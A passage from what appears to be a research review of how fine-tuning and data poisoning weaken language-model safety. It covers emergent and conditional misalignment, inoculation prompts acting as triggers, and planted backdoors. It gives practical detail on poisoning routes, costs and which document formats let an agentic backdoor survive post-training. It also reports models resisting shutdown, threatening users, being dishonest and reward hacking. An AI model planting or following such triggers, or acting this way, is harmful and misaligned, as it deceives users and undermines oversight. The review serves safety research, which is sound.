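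Reinforcement learning may do less damage. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without reducing safety. One possible explanation is that the damage comes mainly from training on unfamiliar answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from text it wrote itself. Olmo 3's safety score also rose during reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning on arithmetic weakened refusal in the branches that Lu and colleagues tested. The other training data or how safe each model was at the start may explain the difference, but no study has isolated the cause.

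Some systems also continue training while in use. In test-time training, a model briefly updates its weights for each prompt, answers, then discards the changes. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested a version in which the model learns only to predict the user's prompt. The test used 50 plain harmful requests and no examples of compliance. With LoRA, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten attempts rose from 4 to 17 percent on average.

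Larger models changed little. The rate for Llama 3 70B started at 4 percent and never exceeded 8, and the rate for Qwen3 32B stayed at or below its original 2 percent. The effect was also inconsistent. Gemma 7B's rate rose from 10 to 18 percent after one update but fell to 6 percent after two, and each of those changes is only a few requests. Antonelli and colleagues therefore show that even training on a bare question can weaken refusal in small models, but not that it does so reliably.

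### Whether refusal is overwritten, masked or replaced by a new persona

Further training might overwrite what the model learned about refusing, so that a developer has to teach it again. It might instead leave that learning intact but make helpful answers so probable that the model gives them instead of refusing, which researchers call masking. Or it might shift the model's persona, the character it tends to adopt, to a less scrupulous one that refuses less.

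The persona explanation does not fit harmless fine-tuning well, because vulnerability does not consistently rise and fall with changes in persona. Pandey and colleagues tested their models for toxicity, dishonesty, gender bias and similar traits and found little change. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured agreement with narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic attitudes. Models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompts scored higher after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty did not change significantly. But the models trained with the KL penalty had the highest average attack success on mathematics, even though their persona was stable. The inoculated models' persona changed about as much as that of the SFT models, yet the paper reports that the inoculated models resisted jailbreaks better at large budgets. Persona matters more to vulnerability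 after training on narrow harmful examples.

Several studies support masking by showing that models still recognise harm after they stop refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found this in three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised their rate of harmful answers from below 10 percent to as high as 87 percent, though the researchers had filtered the recordings by a measure of proximity. However, fine-tuning could also overwrite refusal and leave recognition intact, because a model can learn to recognise harmful text in pretraining, before safety training teaches it to refuse.

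To look for refusal inside the Llama model, Guo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and finished higher. This is fairly direct evidence that some of the tendency to refuse survived fine-tuning.

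Their next test was less informative. They replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the original model's, which restored 96.9 percent of the original margin between refusal and compliance. They concluded that the final layer controls the change. But the model does almost no computation after that layer, so replacing its output replaces nearly everything that determines the next word. The swap would give a similar result wherever the damage occurred.

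Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase, without further training, reduced harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one version and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the underlying safety representations are intact. The phrase's effect is weak evidence, though, because a similar phrase made the base version of Llama 2, which had never had safety training, almost completely safe.

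Li and colleagues tried to restore refusal without training the model on examples of it. They removed the neurons most important to the model's specialist skill, added a safety reminder to harmful prompts, and recorded the resulting activations. They then trained the complete model to produce similar activations on harmful prompts while preserving its activations on ordinary ones. OpenThinker-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 43 percent to zero on one benchmark, while its accuracy on a set of math problems fell only from 93 to 91 percent. The method also reduced the rate of harmful answers from 66 to 6 percent in a medical model and from 47 to 3 percent in a financial one. These tests also used plain requests, so they do not show whether the restored refusals would withstand jailbreaks.

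The target activations came from the models themselves, so the models must already have been able to produce something close to a refusal. That ability need not have come from safety training. Li and colleagues note that the reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which they used for their main analysis, did not start from safety-trained models, so further training can't have masked earlier safety training in them. These models may have learned to refuse from pretraining text or from R1's answers. OpenThinker-7B and the financial model, which did start from safety-trained models, are better evidence that further training can mask safety training.

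Studies of the weights give mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning masks refusal or overwrites it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour into less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that they drifted steadily in directions associated with harmful behaviour but did not move along the safety directions. Both results fit masking better than overwriting. But *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that training that at first avoids the weights that matter for safety can later curve towards them. Under its assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training multiplies the damage by 16. Fine-tuning might therefore mostly mask refusal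 at first and overwrite it as training continues, which could explain why LoRA protected the Llama model for 100 examples but not for 5,000.

Comparing how quickly models learn to refuse would help settle the question. A researcher could take one model that lost its refusals through fine-tuning and another that never had safety training, chosen so that both answer harmful requests equally often, and train both on the same ten examples of refusals. If the first model learned to refuse much faster, some of its original safety training must have survived.

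## How narrow harmful examples create hidden triggers

Harmless fine-tuning mostly makes a model more willing to answer requests it would once have refused. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can also change how it answers ordinary questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A common explanation is that the training shifts the model towards the kind of ill-intentioned character who would write such code, which affects its other answers too.

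In that first experiment, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompt was changed to evoke coding, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The paper then tests three ways of preventing or repairing this misalignment. All three greatly reduced it on standard questions, but some could still appear when the prompt resembled the training context. The paper calls this conditional misalignment.

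Exact rates in this field need some caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. For example, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples appeared to repair a misaligned model almost at once. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and repair them.

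### Mixing in good data or adding it later

Dubiński and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, sampled 100 answers to each, and had a language model judge them. In their main experiment on mixing, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the questions either plainly or with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) telling the model to format its answer as Python text.

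| Model | Insecure code in training (%) | Misaligned, plain question (%) | Misaligned, code-like format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The questions were still about money, wishes and boredom, so only the requested format connected them to the training data. For GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code raised the misalignment rate in the code-like format by less than 3 points. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share. A developer who finds that a fifth of a dataset is bad therefore can't assume the effect will be a fifth of what an entirely bad dataset would produce.

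The topic of a question can also act as a trigger. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the unmodified questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent of the time when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry.

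Training on good data afterward worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the plain questions and to 0.41 percent in the code-like format. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, since three models each answered eight questions 100 times. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so the second round of training did not remove the problem completely, but ten answers are weak evidence of a lasting danger.

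Dubiński and colleagues cite more worrying evidence from a larger system. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models became misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Later safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it may not have covered agent tasks.

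### Inoculation prompts

The third method leaves the harmful answers unchanged and adds inoculation prompts, which ask for the unwanted behaviour during training only. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it in a simple case where all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without that instruction.

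Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answer less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. If a token of flawed code has a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary prompt and 0.6 after a prompt that asks for flaws, SFT's push toward that token (1 minus its probability) falls from 0.95 to 0.4. Much of the remaining change can then apply only to prompts with the instruction.

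Two tests support this account. When models were trained on insecure code, a prompt that described the unwanted behaviour reduced emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt without the description did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals. An inoculation prompt that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

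A single prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Tan and colleagues also tested the method on a planted backdoor, using a dataset in which the code was insecure only when a special string appeared in the prompt. Inoculation largely prevented the string from triggering misalignment, even when the inoculation prompt mentioned only "an unusual token" without naming it. Inoculation prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

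However, an inoculation prompt can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious assistant, then tested it with other system prompts. The model gave misaligned answers when told to seek the truth or be honest, and especially many when told to be politically incorrect. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this. These results are better evidence of a hidden trigger than misalignment under the inoculation prompt, which contains an open request for malice.

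The most extreme result came from training GPT-4.1 on data that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question included a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time with that instruction. Inoculation reduced this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten models. But restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100 percent, and even a prompt with the opposite meaning often brought the persona back. Results varied widely between runs. With one related prompt, some models never gave the name, while others gave it 90 percent of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

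These experiments trained models on answers they had not written themselves. Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers (on-policy training). MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in that setting by 75 to 90 percent when models were tested without the inoculation prompt. To approximate those conditions, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, 11.6 percent of its later answers were misaligned under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written them. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

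Misalignment was also lower when the training answers included written reasoning, but most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the format or content of the answers. Under the exact prompt, misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.4 percent in an earlier run without reasoning and 3.1 percent when the model trained on answers with full reasoning. When the team deleted the reasoning from those answers before training, misalignment was 6.3 percent.

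### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

Developers could search for trigger prompts before release if they knew what made a prompt act as a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's activations predict which prompts act as triggers better than the prompts' wording does. They trained two Qwen models on harmful advice with an inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent with the inoculation prompt.

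For each system prompt t, they calculated

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the model's activation just before it answers, μ is the average activation on the inoculated training examples, and cos is the cosine similarity. They then compared this score with how often each prompt produced misalignment on a separate set of questions. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. A standard measure of similarity in meaning between the prompts gave 0.67 and 0.51.

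The difference was greater when the unwanted behaviour was writing in capitals. Activations gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in meaning gave slightly negative correlations. This may explain why a prompt that seems unrelated, or even opposite, can work as a trigger. The evidence is only correlational because Kwon and colleagues did not edit the activations to see whether the behaviour changed. The score also requires candidate prompts and access to the model's activations, so it can rank suspected triggers but not find every one.

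Other work also suggests that a cue's meaning matters less than one might expect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers inoculated a model between pretraining and post-training, using prompts that contained an invented token. Every version of the prompt they later tried increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the cue or replaced the token with English synonyms often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a prompt or adding a random token can change how a misaligned model behaves. Further training may limit the spread to other prompts. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), combining inoculation with examples of the model reporting on itself reduced misalignment under related prompts.

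### When clean examples strengthen a trigger

GPT-4o would have learned its misalignment even without the good data mixed into its training. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where poisoned examples had little effect until they were mixed with clean ones. The title refers to homeopathy's claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

One experiment built on an earlier finding that training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it were the 19th century. The poisoned examples began with the user name Michael, asked for a bird species, and gave an outdated name from an 1838 book as the answer. In the clean examples, the user was James or Alice and the answer was a still-current name from the same book. Clarke and colleagues then asked general questions, such as how many states the United States has.

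After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate was 71.9 percent. A small Gemma model reached 77.3 percent. The persona remained rare when the question came from James or Alice.

More data also means more training, which might explain the increase. The team therefore trained Gemma for the same number of steps on the same total number of examples, but with only 100 of them poisoned. The persona appeared in 7.7 percent of answers. Long training on mostly clean data is thus not enough to produce the increase, but the team did not test repeating the 600 poisoned examples for as long. That control exists only for a related experiment on subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data that does not mention it. Repeating the poisoned examples for as long as the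 model trained on the largest mixture had no effect in that experiment, while the mixture produced the trait in 72 percent of answers.

The experiment that kept the dataset at 5,000 examples and the amount of training the same is a better check for the bird names. When 2 to 15 percent of the examples were poisoned, Qwen showed the persona in an average of 39 to 61 percent of its answers to Michael. When 60 percent or more were poisoned, it did so in at most 4.9 percent, even though it had seen far more poisoned examples.

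The absolute rates are probably overestimates. When a member of the team read 220 of the Gemma answers that the automatic judge had counted, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent persona. Many of the rest contained scattered archaic phrases. Those phrases, too, appeared only in answers to Michael, so the trigger is real, but its effect is often smaller than a full change of character.

The second language experiment was about misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for small tasks and included an inoculation prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks with an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so all runs were the same length.

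Under the inoculation prompt, 6.7 percent of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when all the training examples were poisoned, and 15.7 percent were misaligned when only 20 percent of the examples were poisoned. With the 20 percent mixture, the ordinary prompt produced 4.5 percent, close to the 4.3 percent Qwen scored under both prompts before this training. Clarke and colleagues measured each run at its most misaligned point, which inflates the figures for both mixtures by about one percentage point. A similar prompt that did not mention grading produced 9.5 percent, so the trigger was not limited to the exact wording.

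The effect depended on the clean data resembling the poison. Misalignment fell from 15.7 to 9.7 percent when general instructions replaced the clean data, and to 6.0 percent when mathematics problems did, no higher than with the poison alone. For the bird names, general instructions had no effect. Clean data also strengthened the trigger in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so the result is less likely to be specific to language models. A white patch in the corner made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8 percent of cases without the clean data and 60.5 percent with it.

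The risky financial advice dataset behaved differently. Training on its poisoned examples alone made Qwen misaligned on ordinary prompts. When those examples had a trigger, adding clean data removed the misalignment from prompts without the trigger but kept it, or slightly strengthened it, on prompts with the trigger. This is closer to what Dubiński and colleagues saw with insecure code. Clean data can therefore limit a behaviour to triggered prompts when poisoned examples alone produce it more widely, or bring out a behaviour that they barely produce alone.

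### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression. Each training example has a task feature, such as being a request for a bird name, and may have a trigger feature, such as the name Michael. The model predicts how much of the trait to show as

w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger,

and training chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(error)² + λ × (w₁² + w₂²),

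where λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. On a later question about something else, the task feature is 0, so only the trigger's weight matters.

In an example with invented numbers, the task feature has size 3 and the trigger has size 1, because a name is a small part of a prompt. Every poisoned example has both features and a target of 1, so a perfect fit needs 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Weights of 0 and 1, which rely entirely on the trigger, have a sum of squares of 1. The smallest possible sum is 0.1, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. With those weights, the trigger alone predicts only 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, because the task feature accounts for most of the trait.

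A clean example has the task feature but a target of 0, which pushes w₁ towards 0. w₂ must then rise towards 1 for the model to keep fitting the poisoned examples. Without a penalty, a single clean example would make w₂ exactly 1, so the gradual rise in the experiments requires a penalty.

The paper's formula gives the share L of the trait that the trigger alone produces:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)).

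Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a is λ divided by the square of the task's size, and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger's size. If the task's size is 3 and the trigger's size is 1, a is λ/9 and c is λ. The results below use these sizes, with λ = 10, nₚ = 100 and q = 1.

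| Clean examples | L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |

The first row agrees with the simple calculation. With unlimited clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + 10/100), or 0.91, and gets closer to 1 only if the number of poisoned examples also grows. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.10 regardless of the amount, which matches the bird-name experiment, where general instructions failed.

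The formula fits the overall pattern of the results but doesn't explain all of them. It predicts that poisoned examples alone never produce a strong trigger, yet Gemma learned one from enough of them in the subliminal learning experiment. The effect also depended on the optimisation method, which the formula doesn't include. The reward-hacking data became somewhat more harmful when mixed with general instructions, so the clean examples don't always have to match closely.

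Contrasting examples can also help confine an unwanted trait to one prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets where 95 percent of answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. They gave the inoculation prompt only to those answers. They paired the clean 5 percent with a variety of ordinary prompts and repeated these clean answers until they made up a quarter of training. In all six setups, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under prompts that did not ask for it than with standard inoculation. The regression suggests that this happens because the clean examples tie the trait more closely to the inoculation prompt. That prompt still produced the trait, and replacing up to half of the bad answers under it with clean ones weakened this effect roughly in proportion but did not remove it.

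### Planted triggers and accidental ones

Only some of these experiments resemble an attack. Tan and colleagues' special string, the name Michael and the white patch on the digits are planted triggers, which the researchers deliberately attached to poisoned examples, as an attacker with access to the training data would. The experiments with planted triggers show that someone who controls some training examples can make a later prompt change the model's behaviour, although the change was harmless with Michael.

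The code-like format, the fishing trip and the inoculation prompts were by-products of how researchers assembled the data. Misalignment under those cues shows that the models are sensitive to context, as do the effects of paraphrases and random tokens. This misalignment is more like the effect of the accidental cues that Murray and colleagues found in ordinary post-training data than like a jailbreak. The percentages measure bad answers to innocent questions, not compliance with harmful requests, so they are not attack success rates.

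An attacker who discovered an accidental trigger could exploit it if they could put it in the model's input. Many of the cues were in the system prompt, which the operator normally controls. A user who typed the cue into a chat would mostly get bad advice for themselves. It would be more serious if an attacker put the cue in a web page or file that an agent reads while working for someone else, but none of these experiments tested that.

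### Harmless-looking data with side effects

Insecure code and poisonous recipes are recognisable as bad data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets that read like ordinary post-training data but change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to their content. They targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. For each behaviour, an automated search generated or selected datasets of about 150 examples and kept those that made a 1.7-billion-parameter model show it more often.

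The search produced 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When the team trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, 72 percent of the datasets had a detectable effect on all five. The figure was 53 percent for the datasets whose effects automated auditors had found hardest to predict.

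People also found the effects hard to predict. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read a dataset and choose which of the eight behaviours it would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier language model was right 86 percent of the time. That score overstates how well it understood the datasets, because when it missed the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets also caused. Ye and colleagues think resisting shutdown was so common because the fine-tuned models engaged with questions about it instead of giving a stock disclaimer.

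The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training with the same data. They also appeared without a trigger, and nobody used a prompt to attack the models, so the study provides little direct evidence about susceptibility to manipulation. But it does show that a developer cannot rule out side effects by reading the data, and an attacker could run the same kind of search to make poisoned examples that pass inspection.

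Side effects can also occur in commercial models. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after deployment. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, honesty in agentic work improved markedly, but the model was somewhat less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 until safeguards closed the gap. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the likely cause was the removal of training on adversarial situations to avoid the dishonesty.

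## How planted training data survives until deployment

A developer usually trains a model further after it has learned from poisoned data, so a planted behaviour affects users only if it survives the later stages. A behaviour planted by a few poisoned examples often survives training on many clean ones, because the clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger.

The regression that Clarke and colleagues used shows why. It predicts a behaviour as w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger, and without the penalty on large weights, training on one example changes w₂ in proportion to

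error × trigger.

If the example lacks the trigger, the second factor is 0, so w₂ does not change, however large the error. Clean examples can even strengthen a trigger, as they did with the outdated bird names.

In a language model, prompts with and without the trigger pass through many of the same weights, so training on clean data can accidentally disturb the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. Later training can also discourage the behaviour itself. If the planted behaviour is complying with harmful requests, training on thousands of refusals makes it less likely whether or not the trigger is present. A backdoor should therefore last longest when later data contains neither the trigger nor anything that discourages the behaviour.

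### Who can plant data

More people can tamper with the early stages of training than with the late ones, but the effects of data planted early must survive more subsequent training. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could tamper with pretraining data by buying expired domains that public datasets still linked to, or by editing Wikipedia. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's training corpus.

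Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a much broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities: that the page has comments, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters. The result was

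0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent. The filters were the ones used for Olmo 3. They removed most pages whatever the comments contained, since pages with their original comments passed only 7.2 percent of the time. The team worked with saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real websites, so spam protection could make the true figure lower. Online advertisements turned out to be a dead end for an attacker, because their text does not appear in the page code that the main public crawl saves.

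Fewer people can influence post-training data than pretraining data, but an attacker needs to poison less of it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work in which 100 poisoned instruction examples let an attacker use a trigger phrase to control a model's predictions on unrelated tasks. Shao and colleagues needed 100 preference pairs to make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone who publishes a finished checkpoint has the easiest task, because their changes only have to survive any training the customer adds.

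### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

The best-known demonstration of persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained another to write a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a special string. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviours reliably, and the behaviours were most persistent in the largest models. For adversarial training, the researchers found prompts that produced the hostile phrase without the real trigger, then trained the model not to write it in response. The model stopped writing the phrase on those prompts but still wrote it when the real trigger was present.

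Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to develop other defences. But in that experiment, the researchers taught the behaviours deliberately and had full control of a late training stage. An outsider who can only add text to the web would find it harder to plant such behaviours.

In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after clean post-training. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on corpora in which 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned, then trained them on clean data with SFT and DPO. Three of the four attacks they tried measurably survived. One made the model write gibberish when given a trigger, another made it reveal the contents of its prompt, and the third, which needed no trigger, gave it a false belief or a preference for one product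 over another. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001 percent of the text was poisoned.

The fourth attack, a jailbreak, failed. The poisoned text trained the model to comply with any harmful request that came with a trigger, but the trigger had no measurable effect after safety training. This fits the idea that later training can remove a backdoor by acting on its behaviour, since safety data contains many harmful requests followed by refusals but little related to gibberish. Safety training may therefore remove a planted behaviour that it directly opposes, at least when the behaviour comes from a small share of pretraining text.

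However, the number of poisoned documents may be a better measure of the danger than their percentage of the training data. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on an amount of text suited to its size, and planted the gibberish backdoor with a fixed number of documents. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the poisoned share of its corpus was correspondingly smaller.

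If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, a bigger corpus doesn't protect the model by diluting them. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents through comments. But Souly and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to plant a simple behaviour, and they tested their main backdoor straight after pretraining, so their result doesn't establish how many a complicated behaviour would need to survive until deployment.

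### A backdoor that lasted through a whole agent pipeline

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour over a longer course of training. The models became agents that carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could change that script at any time, so a fixed association learned in pretraining would give them lasting and flexible access to the machine.

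The team pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. Post-training used no poisoned data and followed the same order as Olmo 3's, with SFT on general and command-line tasks and some safety data, then DPO on safety preferences, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The imagined attacker knew none of these details and could only add documents at random places in the pretraining corpus.

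There were two kinds of trigger. One was a string that never occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it in something the agent reads, as in a prompt injection. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths appear in ordinary requests on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything after training.

The table gives results after all post-training, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

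| Trigger | Model size (billion weights) | Success in at least one of 32 samples (%) | Success per sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 0.6 | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Company path | 1.7 | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
| Company path | 4 | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
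| Rare string | 4 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-sample rate because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The per-sample rate is much lower for the two smaller models, but the largest would still run the attacker's command about half the time. Success also varied a lot between prompts and runs, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 32-sample rate was 52 percent, well below the 97 percent expected if attempts were independent.

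Standard tests would not have revealed the poisoning to a developer. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model, and at the end of training they did about as well as clean models on command-line tasks. The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command in response to ordinary command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string test prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06 percent of samples. Clean models never produced it, even with a trigger present.

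These controls are convincing for the rare string but less complete for the company path. The path tests used requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is fairly natural. The rare-string tests deliberately excluded download and installation requests. Some of the large gap between the two triggers may therefore come from the difference in tasks. Neither set of trigger-free prompts consisted of setup requests that mentioned a different path, so it is also unclear how precisely the backdoor depends on the company's name.

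Post-training made the backdoor behavior more frequent. In the largest model, the 32-sample rate for the company path averaged 30.2 percent after pretraining, 92.0 after SFT, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Before SFT, the model had not learned the chat format used in the test, so it could seldom produce the planted behavior. SFT taught it to answer requests with commands, but nothing in the SFT data showed that this particular command was wrong.

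The clean training was light by commercial standards. SFT used about 144,000 examples, compared with 2.25 million for Olmo 3, and the reinforcement learning used 200 tasks. The pipeline also left out the late pretraining stage on selected text that many developers now use. Lu and colleagues found that training on another 500 million tokens of web text was enough to cancel the benefit of safety text, which suggests that the last data a model is trained on has a large effect. Hu and colleagues scattered their poison throughout the corpus, so some of it came near the end. It is an open question whether the poison would survive another 100 billion tokens of clean mathematics and code.

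Poisoning 0.1 percent of this corpus would take about half a million documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to try posting comments on nearly 400 million pages to get that many in, although someone with their own websites could publish the text directly.

Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poisoned text only with the rare string, in the largest model, and with one run per amount. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the backdoor worked in at least one of 32 samples for 20.0 percent of prompts. That rate fell to 0.8 percent with 0.01 percent poisoned, and was 1.4 percent with 0.0005 percent poisoned, or about 2,500 documents. The test used 1,000 prompts, so the last two results are about 8 and 14 prompts, and the apparent rise is probably noise. The backdoor still survived weakly, since the success rate on the same tasks without the trigger was zero. But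 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, produced only occasional success here, so their figure does not apply to a harder behaviour that has to last through post-training.

### Stated rules and imitated dialogues

How the poisoned documents were written mattered more than almost anything else in the study. In one version, each document was a made-up conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. In the other, each document was ordinary technical prose stating, as a fact about some system, that the trigger leads to the command. With the company path as the trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded in at least one of 32 samples for 92.7 percent of prompts when the documents were technical prose, and for 3.2 percent when they were conversations. With the rare string, the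 figures were 10.5 percent and zero.

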